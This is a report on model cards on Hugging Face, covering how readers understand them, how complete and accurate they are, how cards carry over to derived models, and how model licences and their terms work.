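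Readers can misread some words because they look familiar. One analyst took "bias" in its statistical sense, as a model fitting its training data too closely, and pointed out that bias in this sense has nothing to do with discrimination.

### Warnings that nobody could act on

A section on unintended uses is meant to stop people from using a model for tasks it cannot do, but one analyst asked, "how would I know what [is] unintended?" Another said they wouldn't worry too much about safety and ethics, depending on the analysis. The standard card's short ethics text described the training data as "fairly neutral", and one expert asked what that meant. Another expert called such statements a cop-out because they amount to admitting that there is some bias somewhere.

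The interactive card had ready-made test sentences that mentioned race, gender and other sensitive attributes, to get readers thinking about unfair results. Only four analysts thought such features could start a discussion, and most preferred to type their own sentences. Two objected to adding more guidance on ethics and safety because it could give readers a false sense of security.

A usable warning would have to name the specific misuse and explain why it is wrong, as an example from medicine shows. *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, 2026) describes INFLUENCE, a tool that estimates the risk that breast cancer will return in patients who have completed curative treatment. People also used it to choose a first treatment and got inadequate recommendations. "Not for clinical decisions" would be useless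 here, since the tool is for clinicians. A usable warning would be "Do not use this to choose a first treatment, because it learned only from patients who had finished theirs." Writing this warning requires knowing both the data and the clinic, and the AI developers whom Mingels and colleagues interviewed said that they could not identify such misuses on their own.

### Which fixes need an interactive card?

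The interactive card made many changes at once, and several would work just as well in the ordinary text file on a Hugging Face page.

| Change | What it is for | Possible in plain text? |
|---|---|---|
| Bulleted summary at the top, with the task and possible outputs highlighted | Showing quickly what the model does | Yes |
| Less jargon, and technical detail that opens on request | Keeping detail out of a beginner's way | Yes |
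| Definitions, and notes on how to read each chart | Making test results intelligible | Yes |
| Warnings, for example about old training data | Drawing attention to limits | Yes |
| Alert when a result rests on few examples | Preventing false confidence | Yes, for groups the developer has tested |
| Box for typing a sentence and disputing the answer | Showing behaviour directly | No |
| Upload of the reader's own data, or choice of new groups to test | Checking the model against the reader's own case | No |

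The small-sample alert came from watching an expert who judged the model good for one group of people, then changed their mind on noticing how few sentences the score was based on. A developer can easily put the sample size beside the score, in the same type size.

Eighteen of the 20 analysts found the interactive card easier to read and understand. Sixteen credited its visual and interactive elements, 15 the chance to add examples, 13 the layout and 6 the language. Four complained of information overload. Eighteen described, without prompting, how they would share the card with colleagues. One analyst, whose team had trouble communicating with its data scientist, thought the card might help.

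These figures measure what the analysts liked more than what they understood. Everyone saw the standard card first, and then a researcher walked them through the interactive one, so by the second card they had spent some time on the model and had help. Crisan and colleagues do not report how many could describe the model correctly from the interactive card alone, and they did not test the changes separately. They do conclude that the benefits of interaction came mainly through careful choices of wording, layout and warnings. These simpler changes may therefore provide much of the gain to anyone without the time to build an interactive card.

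### Does Hugging Face's own study disagree?

Hugging Face ran a smaller study in the same year, while preparing a guidebook on model cards. Its eight respondents, according to *User Studies*, were two machine-learning engineers, a developer advocate, a policy manager who also did AI research, a research intern, a lawyer working on technology regulation, a monetisation lead and an executive assistant. When asked what they most needed to know about a model, three said its task, two said its training data, and two said how to use it, with code.

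They reacted to three formats. The first was the existing card for distilgpt2, a small text-generating model, which they found concise, complete and readable. The second was an interactive card by Nazneen Rajani, who also co-authored the study of the 20 analysts. A few really liked it, but most found it overwhelming. The third was partly interactive, and several found it overwhelming too, though less so.

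Eighteen of the 20 analysts preferred a page of charts and input boxes, the kind of card that put off most of the eight respondents. These results seem to conflict, but the two groups saw the cards under different conditions. The analysts worked with data and had an hour and a guide. One of them imagined loading a file of customer data and presenting the charts to the boss. An executive assistant or a lawyer is less likely to have such a file, and the page offers little without one. The plain cards also differed, since the analysts' card was split between two pages and the respondents' card was tidy.

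As a compromise, the respondents suggested keeping a simple card as the base and adding the interactive tool as a layer for advanced readers. This fits the other study, in which four analysts found the interactive card too much and one expert called the mock-up cluttered. Hiding detail in collapsible sections is not a complete answer, as some of the eight liked them and others did not.

Eight people are too few to show whether the assistant and the engineers wanted different things. Hugging Face did not check whether anyone had understood the cards, so respondents who considered the plain card "readable" might still have described the model wrongly.

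### What users ask, and where the answers would go

The public discussion boards on model pages show what people still want to know after reading a card, or when they haven't read it. *Answering User Questions about Machine Learning Models through Standardized Model Cards* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2025) gathered the discussions from May 2022 to January 2024 and used a language model to identify the 11,278 that contained a question. About 31% never got a reply. Questions not answered within a day were unlikely ever to be answered, so the card is often the only help available.

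To see whether model cards could do more, two of the researchers read a random sample and found 419 questions. They tried to match each question to a section of the nine-part template that Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, and could place 178 (42.5%). About half (88) belonged under model details, such as how the developers trained the model, what licence it has and how much text it can take in at once. Another 38 concerned intended uses and 27 the training data. None belonged under ethical considerations.

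Of the questions without a place in the template, 82 were about how to use the model, such as how to load it or phrase an instruction, and 19 were about the memory or hardware it needs. If the template had a section for each of these topics, simple addition suggests that about two thirds of all the questions would have a place in it. The rest were mostly about particular errors, future versions, or training the model further, which a card can't answer in advance.

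A model card can have a place for an answer without giving it in a form the asker can use. Toma and colleagues also checked the cards as they stood before each question and found 22 cases in which the answer was already there. Some of these answers were among the labels at the top of the page, where an engineer would look, and others were on the base model's card, a problem the analysts also ran into. Studies of thousands of cards have directly measured completeness, including how often cards lack such information altogether.

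These questions, like the threads that Liu, Yu and colleagues read, leave out people who gave up early. An office worker puzzled by the word "auto-regressive" would probably not ask about it on the model's page, where its developers would see the question.

### Shorter formats for clinicians, patients and the public

The largest experiment with lay readers concerns AI systems in use rather than downloadable models. For *Impact Assessment Card* (2025), Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues recruited 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the American public who matched the population in age, sex and race. Each person worked with a short card on one system and a full report on another. The systems were a supermarket checkout that recognises faces and a car-park camera that reads number plates. Members of the public then wrote to whoever had installed the system, giving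 reasons for either thanking them or asking them to remove it.

Two of the researchers graded the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used. The public averaged 2.92 with the card and 1.91 with the report, and finished about a minute sooner with the card. Developers and compliance experts also wrote clearly better emails with the card, so the short format did not disadvantage readers who could handle the long one. Having readers argue from a document shows more of what they understood than having them rate it. But even with the card, the public's average was below the scale's midpoint of 3, and the study compared the card with a long report rather than a Hugging Face page.

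Liking a format is a poor guide to understanding it. *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) asked 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals to choose between two similar models for a media task, such as transcribing speech for subtitles. Everyone did this once with the risk sections of the original model cards and once with a restructured report, which tied each risk to particular uses, ranked the risks and suggested countermeasures. Raters scored people's explanations of their choices, and developers and designers gave significantly better ones with the restructured report. The media professionals, who come closest to non-specialists, also improved, but by an amount that could be chance in a group of 37. Yet they were the most likely to prefer the restructured report (70%, compared with 58% of developers). The enthusiasm of the 18 analysts is similarly weak evidence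 that they understood what they read.

After reading about risks, the developers and media professionals were less confident in their choice. Part of the drop is probably unrelated to format, since everyone also read about a real failure, such as a transcription model that invented violent language during pauses in speech. Less confidence may well be an improvement for a reader who began by trusting a description.

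Mingels and colleagues interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands about three descriptions of the same medical prediction model: a model card, a "Model Facts" sheet inspired by drug labels, and the TRIPOD-AI checklist, which researchers use when they publish such models. Participants liked the model card least and the first page of Model Facts most, though everyone saw the formats in the same order.

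The clinicians mainly wanted to compare the patient in front of them with the patients in the training data. They asked how many patients the data included, where those patients came from and whom the developers had left out, such as pregnant women. They were less happy with the area under the curve (AUC), a common measure of how well a model ranks cases. An AUC of 0.88 means that the model scores a patient with the condition above a patient without it 88% of the time. A doctor cannot work out from this how many sick patients the model will miss at the threshold the hospital uses. The clinicians suggested counts of false positives and false negatives, which they already know from diagnostic tests.

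They also wanted a short version first, with the option to see more, inside the software where they use the model. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a design that applies this principle to test results, displaying the same record in a technical view and a plain one. Where the technical view flags missing settings, the plain view shows "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." People interviewed about the design said that it saved them time. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show what a lay reader would conclude from that sentence.

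Better wording can only help so much. In *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same 16 interviews and criticised their own earlier assumption that doctors hesitate over AI because they lack information. They now found that clinicians learned about a system largely by trying it out, and cared more about what to do with its output than about how it worked. Because it draws on the same interviews, this is not independent evidence, but it does support keeping a box where readers can try the model, even if the charts are removed.

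In *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels*, Yoo, Stroud and colleagues (2025) showed 18 heart patients a phone-screen label that opened with a summary of what an AI tool does, how accurate it is, whether clinicians recommend it and whether the American regulator has cleared it. The patients wanted more detail about the technology, but they also gave weight to clinicians' recommendations and regulatory clearance. A Hugging Face page offers few such outside signals beyond the developer's name. In *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence* (2025), 33 participants (78.6%) said labels would be necessary for AI tools in their care, while a few worried that labels would confuse people or oversimplify.

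The worry about oversimplifying has some basis. In *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) showed a label modelled on household appliance energy labels to 16 people who work with AI or are interested in it. Participants found it quicker to take in than a research paper or a Hugging Face card, and useful for decision-makers without technical knowledge. However, the label's overall grade combines accuracy with speed and electricity use. Of the two image classifiers on the sample labels, the one graded A overall was right 63% of the time and the one graded C was right 81% of the time. The badger ecologist, who cares about accuracy and can leave her laptop running overnight, would pick the wrong model if she chose by overall grade.

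### Rewriting an opening for an office worker

*AI Model Cards for a Policy Audience* (Brooks, Huang and Mace, 2024) quotes the opening of Meta's card for Llama 3.1, a language model from 2024. The card introduces the model as "an auto-regressive language model" with "an optimized transformer architecture". Meta then explains that the tuned versions use supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with human feedback "to align with human preferences for helpfulness and safety". Further down, the card lists 15 trillion tokens of training data and a cutoff of December 2023.

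Brooks and colleagues offer their own version for policymakers, which begins "The AI model uses mathematical functions to predict meaningful relationships between text segments". This is easier to read and may help a legislator ask good follow-up questions. But the sentence still describes how the model works, and it wouldn't tell an office worker what to type. The simplification also changed a fact, replacing Meta's "publicly available sources" with data "downloaded from the internet".

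Someone who wants to know whether the model can help with the morning's email might do better with this:

> Llama 3.1 writes text, so you can ask it to shorten a report or draft a reply to a customer. Those tasks need a version with "Instruct" in its name, because the version on this page only continues text that you have started. It was trained on text up to December 2023 and has no later information unless you paste it in. It has no access to your company's files, so if you ask about a contract, it may invent an answer that sounds right, and you need to check every name, date and figure. In technical terms, it is an auto-regressive transformer trained on about 15 trillion tokens, and the tuned versions use supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with human feedback.

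The first line gives the input and output, which is where four of the analysts failed. "Auto-regressive" means the model writes one piece of a word at a time, each based on what came before, and "transformer" is the design of the network. Neither term helps an office worker decide anything, but an engineer may need both, so they move to the bottom.

The second paragraph covers the difference between base and derived models. Meta's opening mentions "tuned versions" without explaining that most people want one of them. A newcomer who downloads the base version and asks it a question may get more questions instead of an answer.

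The rewrite replaces the cutoff date with its consequence for the reader, since a date in a list of technical facts does not warn anyone against asking about this year's tax rates. It drops the phrase about helpfulness and safety, which describes Meta's aims in training and which a lay reader could easily take as a promise. Instead, it includes a specific mistake, asking about a contract the model has never seen, and what to check.

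The rewrite is longer than Meta's first two sentences and leaves out the licence, the languages and the test results, which would have to follow. Like the version for policymakers, it has not been tested. A test would take an afternoon. Ten office workers could each read it for 40 seconds and then, without the text in front of them, say what the model does, which version they would download and what they would not trust it with.

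## How complete and accurate are model cards?

The readers in those tests always had a card with something written on it. Across the platform, a visitor may find no card, a card whose useful parts are blank, or a complete card that is inaccurate. Researchers have measured all three problems, but people tend to call them all "poor documentation", and some of the best-known percentages measure something narrower than they seem to.

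### Is there a card?

Most models on Hugging Face had no model card in 2022. In *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets*, Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues (2023) found non-empty cards for 21,902 of the 55,280 models on the platform on 4 July 2022, or 39.6%. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) found cards for 32,111 of the 74,970 models there three months later, or 42.8%, although the paper's text gives 44.2%. The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of all downloads.

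By 2025 the share of models with a card had risen to 67%, according to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*. But the platform had grown much faster, so the number of models without a card rose from about 43,000 to roughly 600,000. Popular models almost always have a card. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) found cards for 993 of the top 1,000 models, and *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found them for 498 of the 500 most-downloaded models on 11 January 2026.

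Most of these counts include any card file that exists, whatever its content. The shortest card in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* had 11 characters, and half of the cards had no more than about 238 words. PTMPicker, which treated empty cards as missing, excluded more than half of its models.

### Are the sections filled in?

Liang and colleagues wrote a program that stripped code and tables from the 32,111 cards and searched the headings and text for words associated with each topic. A mention of CO2, for instance, marked a section on environmental impact. By this measure, 74.3% of cards covered training, 17.4% limitations, 15.4% evaluation and 2.0% environmental impact. Among the 100 most-downloaded models, 39% of cards covered limitations and 47% evaluation. *Learning From the Best* (2026) cites a study in which the 1,000 most-downloaded models scored higher than the 1,000 least-downloaded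 on a five-point scale of documentation quality.

Developers fill in the training section most often, but it probably helps non-specialists least. Its most common content was a list of settings, such as how many times the model went through its training examples. Software probably generated many of these lists, and it certainly generated most of the environmental sections, since 542 of the 639 matched the standard text of two automatic training tools. The share of cards with a limitations section was falling by about 0.3 percentage points a week.

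Evaluation sections also tended to report one average for a whole test set, a practice that the 2019 proposal for model cards was meant to end.

A program that looks for headings and keywords can't easily tell a completed section from a blank one. Lang Oreamuno and colleagues read a random sample of 378 cards by hand, with two people sorting the sections. A heading for intended use appeared on 52.4% of the cards, but 31% of the cards had the heading with nothing under it. For training data, 57.7% had the heading and 30.2% left the section blank. Other sections contained text that had little to do with their headings. About one card in the sample had a section on ethical considerations. One model whose card lacked such a section imitated the tweets of Mike Pence, a former American vice-president.

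Many sections of model cards are blank because Hugging Face's default template supplies headings with a request for details, and many uploaders never replace the request. Counting headings therefore overstates how much documentation has improved. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) found that among cards up to 2022, 4,546 had a section on risks, and 4,179 of those sections (92%) contained some information. Among cards up to 2024, 64,116 had such a section, but only 9,668 (15%) contained any information, because 52,983 still had the template's request in place. The number of cards with a risk section grew about fourteenfold, while the number that described a risk only a little more than doubled.

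Rao and colleagues report that about 86% of all 450,000 cards had no risk section. *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, which appears to use the same collection, reports that about 85% of the risk sections that did exist had no substance. Together, these figures imply that only about 2% of cards in 2024 gave readers any information about risk.

Liu and colleagues, who studied discussion threads, cite an earlier study of 159,000 models with less extreme results. It found that 14% disclosed their training data and 18% reported something about bias. *ES-Trace* (2026), a narrower study, also found sparse documentation. It scored the cards of 26 models that can write code, rating each from 0 to 5 on 20 aspects of ethical sourcing. The average was 1.77, and 55% of the scores were zero. The cards mostly covered the governance of models and data and largely neglected social and labour matters.

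### Popular models and broad keywords

Chae and colleagues found "safety-specific fields" on 376 of their 500 cards, or 75.2%. Part of the apparent improvement on 2% is real, since large developers make many of the most popular models and write longer cards. But the analysis used a keyword search with very broad terms. The list for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons includes any word beginning with "capabilit", and the list for information security includes "capabilities" and "availability". A card that praises a model's writing capabilities therefore counts as touching on both weapons and security. Any word beginning with "environment" counts towards environmental impact, so an instruction to set up a Python environment would qualify.

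This probably explains why 256 of the 500 cards seem to address weapons of mass destruction. The 75.2% is best read as an upper bound. The other quarter of the cards may be more informative, because even such a loose search found no safety field on them.

Chae and colleagues also found the safety sections mostly too vague to check. A typical card warns that the model "may generate harmful content" without saying what the developers tested, what went wrong, or what kind of request causes the problem. How much a card covered depended mainly on who had made the model. Cards from Meta and Google used many of the keywords, while those for Alibaba's Qwen models used few.

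*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 Hugging Face model cards, chosen to span different types and sizes of model. It rated each topic as detailed, merely mentioned or absent, which is a better test than searching for keywords. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's design, test results and computing requirements. Around 65% covered safety testing and around 60% covered bias or out-of-scope uses, though often superficially.

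Their paper also shows why programs struggle to find information on a card. The 100 cards had 947 different section names. Information on how to use the model appeared under 97 names, evaluation under 52 and training under 38. Readers comparing two models have the same problem, since both cards may give the relevant facts under completely different headings.

*Model Hubs and Beyond* (Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues, 2025) examines the cards of the 500 most-downloaded models that classify text as positive, negative or neutral, as of August 2024. Four people checked every card against the 39 items in Hugging Face's template, marking each item as fully, partly or not covered, and the study used the majority rating. About 80% of the models lacked detailed information about the model and its training. There was no information about direct use on 85% of the cards, about bias, risks and limitations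 on 96%, or about uses to avoid on 99%. Information in the wrong place counted as partial coverage, so poor organization alone does not explain these gaps.

For 23% of the models, nobody had recorded what the output meant, which would stop a non-specialist at once. These models return "LABEL_0" or "LABEL_2", and neither reading the card nor trying the model on the page shows which label means "positive". A shop owner would have to type in some obviously happy and angry reviews to find out.

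However, the top 100 models account for over 99.99% of the downloads of all 1,207 models of this kind. The other 400 models in the sample therefore had hardly any users, and their cards lower the averages.

The studies disagree widely about how often a card covers limits or risks, and the sample and the definition explain most of the difference.

| Study | Cards | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
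| Liang and colleagues | All 32,111, October 2022 | Words about limitations | 17.4% |
| Liang and colleagues | The 100 most-downloaded, October 2022 | Words about limitations | 39% |
| Rao and colleagues | About 450,000, July 2024 | A section on risks | About 14% |
| *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, with Rao and colleagues' total | About 450,000, 2024 | A section with information in it | About 2% |
| Kadasi and colleagues | 500 sentiment models, August 2024 | Any information, judged by people | About 4% |
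| Mamirov and colleagues | 100 varied models, 2025 | Safety testing at least mentioned | About 65% |
| Chae and colleagues | The 500 most-downloaded, January 2026 | A safety field, found by keyword | 75.2% |

Users can therefore expect a few general cautions on the card for a well-known model from a large company, but nothing about the limits of a little-used model that fits a special purpose, such as one the badger ecologist might download.

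### What an automatic score adds up

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used a free tool to assess 97,940 Hugging Face models, all those with more than 100 downloads from a list of 2.9 million. The tool reads each model's page and produces an AI bill of materials, a structured list of the model's components, origins and licences that other software can read. It then scores the list for completeness. The average score was 54.3 out of 100.

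The arithmetic suggests that the typical model is not half documented, despite how that sounds. The tool divides its fields into five categories and calculates the share it could fill in each. It multiplies each share by the category's weight, adds the results, and deducts a percentage if too many important fields are missing. The table applies the weights to the average coverage in each category and to the lowest coverage that Erfan and colleagues observed.

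| Category | Weight | Average coverage | Points | Lowest coverage | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% | 20.0 | 100% | 20.0 |
| Metadata | 20 | 40% | 8.0 | 40% | 8.0 |
| Basic identity, including licence | 20 | 81.8% | 16.4 | 71.5% | 14.3 |
| Model card | 30 | 19.5% | 5.9 | 6% | 1.8 |
| Links to outside sources | 10 | 68% | 6.8 | 50% | 5.0 |
| Total | 100 | | 57.0 | | 49.1 |
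| After a 5% deduction | | | 54.2 | | 46.6 |

The last figure is the lowest score in the collection. A model gets about 47 points just for being on the platform, because the tool can always fill in a name, a version, a web address and the format of the list itself. The average model scored less than eight points above that. The model card category, which reflects what developers wrote for readers, was only 19.5% complete, and even this category includes technical items such as vocabulary size.

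The tool found training datasets for 39% of models, technical limitations for 16.7% and an assessment of safety risks for 9.8%. The figure for limitations is close to the 17.4% that Liang and colleagues found in 2022, even though Erfan and colleagues excluded models with few downloads.

The tool recorded zero for some fields, including intended use, ethical considerations and test metrics. It evidently misses these sections, since Meta and Google publish sections on intended use and the hand-sorted sample from 2022 contained plenty of them. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that their extraction method may affect which fields appear. Their finding that only 211 models (0.2%) had a meaningful description also reflects the tool's output, and a person reading the same pages would surely find more.

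Erfan and colleagues also report that model-card coverage has a correlation of 0.89 with the total score, and conclude that model cards are the main driver of completeness. A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. But the model-card category is part of the total, so the two are bound to move together. How closely they do so depends on each category's variation and weight. Model-card coverage has a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 10.5 percentage points, and at a weight of 30, a change of that size moves the total by about 3.1 points. The same calculation gives 1.7 points for outside links and 1.2 for basic identity.

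If the categories were unrelated, their combined spread would be √(3.1² + 1.7² + 1.2²), or about 3.73 points. Dividing each category's spread by that figure gives correlations with the total of roughly 0.83, 0.46 and 0.32, compared with the reported 0.89, 0.66 and 0.35. Most of the reported pattern therefore follows from how the total is calculated. Metadata has almost no correlation with the total for the same reason, since nearly every model scores the same 40% on it. Erfan and colleagues caution that these figures reflect how much each category contributes, not cause and effect.

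Scores also depend on what their designers think is important. *AI Transparency Atlas* gives 45 of its 100 points to safety testing and severe risks, and none for a valid file format. Three language models search public sources, rate each topic and vote. Mamirov and colleagues used this system on 50 models for less than three dollars in total. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, and most other developers scored below 60%. Mamirov and colleagues checked that the system could handle many kinds of model and document, but not that its ratings matched those of human readers.

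### Is what the card says true?

The findings so far concern whether model cards include the information. Only Kadasi and colleagues ran the models and compared the results with the cards. They found that about 88% of the authors who reported a score had overstated their model's performance.

The score is F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. The earlier example, with 90% precision and 72% recall, has an F1 of 0.80. About 60% of the 500 cards gave no usable F1 score, which leaves at most 200 models to compare. Almost none of these cards specified the test data, so Kadasi and colleagues could not repeat the original tests. They instead used three well-known collections: tweets, Amazon product reviews and sentences from financial news. They counted a model's score as overstated if the model did worse on these collections than its card reported.

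A model can fail this comparison even if its author reported its performance honestly. For example, a model trained on hotel reviews that scores 0.85 on other hotel reviews will probably score lower on tweets. The 88% also appears to include even small shortfalls.

Language is a bigger problem. The tweets and the financial sentences are in English, but many of the 500 models have names that mark them as German, Arabic, Russian, Japanese or Indonesian. Kadasi and colleagues' main example of a popular model that performs badly, german-sentiment-bert, ranks 12th by downloads but 266th by its score on the easier tweets. A German model's low score on English tweets is very weak evidence about its card.

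The unexplained labels could also have widened the gap, because a tester who takes "LABEL_0" to mean negative when it means positive would score a good model as a poor one.

The test probably also hides some real overstatement, because Kadasi and colleagues scored the models on the complete collections, including the parts meant for training. About 55 of the 500 models had been trained on one of these collections and had already seen some of the questions, so their scores are probably too high.

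In a second test, all the models classified the same 1,000 comments from Reddit forums about ten Asian countries, which four students had labelled by hand. The average F1 was 0.41, compared with 0.74 on their model cards. Random guessing among three equally common answers would score about 0.33. But the students often disagreed (their agreement was 0.46, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), so no model could have scored very high.

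The evidence supports the view that a score on a model card is a poor predictor of how the model will perform on other people's text. This matters more to users than the charge that nine in ten authors inflate their results, which the evidence does not support. A shop owner whose reviews are full of slang should expect a lower score than the card reports, and can estimate the difference by labelling a few hundred reviews and counting how many the model gets right.

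Neither a model's popularity nor the completeness of its card helped much in picking a good model. The correlation between a model's rank by downloads and its rank by F1 was never above 0.27, and it turned slightly negative on most of the texts after Kadasi and colleagues trained all the models further on the same data. The correlation between card completeness and F1 was at most 0.23. The language problem makes these figures less certain too, but the true correlations would have to be very strong to change the advice.

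### Copies and compressed versions

A card carried over from a base model can also be wrong about the altered model it accompanies. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* excluded derived models from its sample because their cards often extend the base model's card, and gives a compressed copy of Meta's Llama 2 as an example. The test results in such a card usually come from the base model, not the altered copy. If the person who removed the refusals from Qwen3.8-27B had copied a paragraph from Alibaba about what the model refuses, that paragraph would now be false. Chae and colleagues likewise argue that the base developer's safety test results do not automatically apply to a model that someone else has altered.

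Copying is common. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* started with 9,668 cards that contained information on risks, but nearly three quarters were duplicates, and removing them left 2,672. Copying also raises automatic scores. The tool in the bill-of-materials study gave credit for the text and links on a page regardless of their source, and many of the 269 models that shared the highest score, 68.7, were compressed copies of Llama, Gemma and Qwen models in the GGUF format.

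If a model's page names its base model, a reader can take into account that the card may have been copied from it. In *Visible but Not Yet Curatable*, Lu, Qian and Jin (2026) collected 191,375 pages from a May 2026 search of Hugging Face for small, compressed and otherwise derived models. Of these, 53.5% named an earlier model in their metadata, 65.2% gave a task, and 14.4% gave a subject area such as medicine. Some of the small models may be originals with no base model to name, so the share of derived models that don't name one is probably lower than the remaining 46.5%.

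The researchers also tested whether software could tell from a page what kind of model it described, and an expert checked 300 of its answers. The software was right for every fine-tuned and compressed model in the sample, but for only 55% of those in the merged or mixed group. A visitor can therefore usually learn that a file is a compressed copy, but finding out what went into a merged model is much harder.

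Lu and colleagues checked 2,214 research articles behind such models to see whether a librarian could identify, cite and preserve each model from the public record. At least one useful clue appeared in 90.7% of the articles. Only 18.1% combined usable evidence of the model's origin with a concrete release such as code, and only 6.1% also had a link and released something more than code, such as weights or data. These figures do not measure the share of model cards that are adequate, since most uploaders never write an article.

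In a related check, an expert looked at 200 of these articles for the model's origin and found one clear base model in 56 of them. In 158, the evidence was good enough to name a family, such as Llama or Qwen. But a family contains models of very different sizes and abilities, so a reader who knows only the family cannot tell which test results apply.

Lu and colleagues give the small reasoning model MobileLLM-R1-360M as an example of good documentation. Its card identifies it as a fine-tuned model and cites the article that introduced it, and the model tree on its page names the exact base model, MobileLLM-R1-360M-base. The weights, the code, the sources of the training data and a licence for research use are all available to inspect. Visitors can check whether a result applies to this model or to its base model.

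## What does a model's licence allow?

A licence is a permission, usually with conditions, from whoever holds the rights in a work. A model's licence determines whether people may copy the weights, alter them, share the altered version and make money from it, and what they must do in return. MobileLLM-R1-360M has a research licence, so a firm could find everything on its page in order and still have no right to build a product on it. Gupta (2025), in *Demystifying Hugging Face Licenses*, a guide in a law journal, adds that a licence can determine whether researchers may commercialise their work later.

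People need this permission because of copyright. In nearly every country, the author of a text, photograph or program holds the copyright from the moment of making it. Nobody else may copy, adapt or distribute the work without consent, apart from exceptions such as quotation. If a developer uploads a model without a licence, then by default nobody else has permission to use it, even if they can download it. A platform's terms of service may give visitors some rights within the site, but a hospital would be unwise to rely on them for a tool in daily use.

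Chae and colleagues found an explicit licence for 425 of their 500 popular models (85.0%), which leaves 75 whose users had no stated permission.

### The main kinds of licence

Any licence consists of permissions (what the user may do), duties (what the user must do) and prohibitions (what the user may not do). *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this scheme to compare the licences of datasets, models and software. The table applies it to the kinds of licence a visitor is most likely to meet.

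| Kind | Example | Permits | Requires | Forbids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | MIT, Apache 2.0 | Using, altering, sharing, selling | Keeping the copyright notice and licence text | Almost nothing |
| Copyleft | GPL-3 | Using, altering, sharing, selling | Sharing altered versions under the same licence, with source code | Adding restrictions |
| Share-alike | CC BY-SA 4.0 | Using, altering, sharing, selling | Crediting the author and sharing altered versions on the same terms | Adding restrictions |
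| Non-commercial | CC BY-NC 4.0 | Using, altering and sharing without a commercial purpose | Crediting the author | Commercial use |
| Developer's own | Llama 3.1 | Using, altering, sharing, selling | Passing on the licence and a notice, and displaying "Built with Llama" | Breaking the use policy; use by the very largest companies without Meta's consent |
| Developer's own | Ergo | Using, altering, sharing, selling | Including the licence with every copy | Breaking the use policy; selling hosted access above a revenue limit without a separate contract |
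| Responsible AI | CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, for the image generator Stable Diffusion | Using, altering, sharing, selling | Binding the next user to the same use restrictions | A list of uses, some of them medical or legal |

Most models have permissive licences. Jewitt and colleagues tallied the licences of 605,367 models in April 2025, and 62.8% were permissive. Another 19.0% were licences written specially for machine learning, such as Meta's. Non-commercial licences made up about 3%, copyleft and share-alike licences about 1%, and 13.5% were classed as unknown.

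For most private users, the MIT and Apache 2.0 licences have the same practical effect. Both require someone to keep the licence notice only when they pass the model on, so an ecologist who sorts photographs on her own laptop has no such duty. The main difference is that Apache 2.0 explicitly licenses the contributors' patents, while MIT does not mention patents. Apache's patent licence ends for anyone who sues claiming that the work infringes their patent.

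Copyleft started with software, where "source code" has a clear meaning. For a model, the term could mean the training data, the training program or the weights themselves, and this ambiguity may be one reason few developers release models under the GPL.

A "non-commercial" licence restricts how a model is used, regardless of who uses it. Creative Commons treats a use as commercial if its main aim is commercial advantage or payment. A charity that sells reports made with a non-commercially licensed model may therefore break the licence, while a company employee who runs the model at home as a hobby does not.

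Licences that developers write themselves vary most. Meta requires a company to ask for a separate licence if its products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 3.1 came out, which affects only a handful of companies. Amazon's licence for Ergo has a threshold that ordinary firms can reach. According to KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026), a German trade article, a firm that offers other people access to Ergo through a hosted service needs its own contract with Amazon once it earns $20 million in a year. That figure includes all of the firm's revenue and that of affiliated companies, not just earnings from Ergo. But a small firm that builds Ergo into its own product, such as a support chat, may sell that product freely. NVIDIA's Open Model Agreement (2026) comes close to a permissive licence. It allows commercial use and altered versions, and NVIDIA claims no ownership of the output.

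Terms can also change between versions of the same model. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024), a marked-up comparison of the two texts, shows that the Llama 3 licence forbade using the model's output to improve any other large language model, and that the 3.1 licence no longer contains this ban. According to KIberblick, Amazon's licence for Ergo has no rule on this.

Responsible AI licences, often called RAILs, combine free reuse with a list of forbidden uses. In OpenRAIL-M, "Open" means that commercial use is allowed, and "M" stands for "model". *SIL-AI-RAIL-M*, which lacks "Open" in its name, also restricts commercial use. A visitor who sees "rail" in a label should check for both forbidden uses and commercial restrictions.

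### How terms pass down a lineage

Because a derived model contains its base model's weights in altered form, anyone who shares it also shares the base developer's work and needs that developer's permission. The maker of a derived model can license only their own contribution, so they can add limits but cannot remove those that came with the base model. For example, jaxreissner put a non-commercial label on Echo, the small model with an empty card, but a user of Echo also has to follow the base model's licence, Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT*.

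When several licences apply, the user must perform the duties in all of them. If one permits something that another forbids, the user may not do it, because they need every rights holder's consent. Jewitt and colleagues use "conflict" only for cases where one licence requires what another forbids, so the user cannot obey both. For example, a base model's licence might require anyone who shares the software to publish its source code, while the licence of the program that includes the model forbids this.

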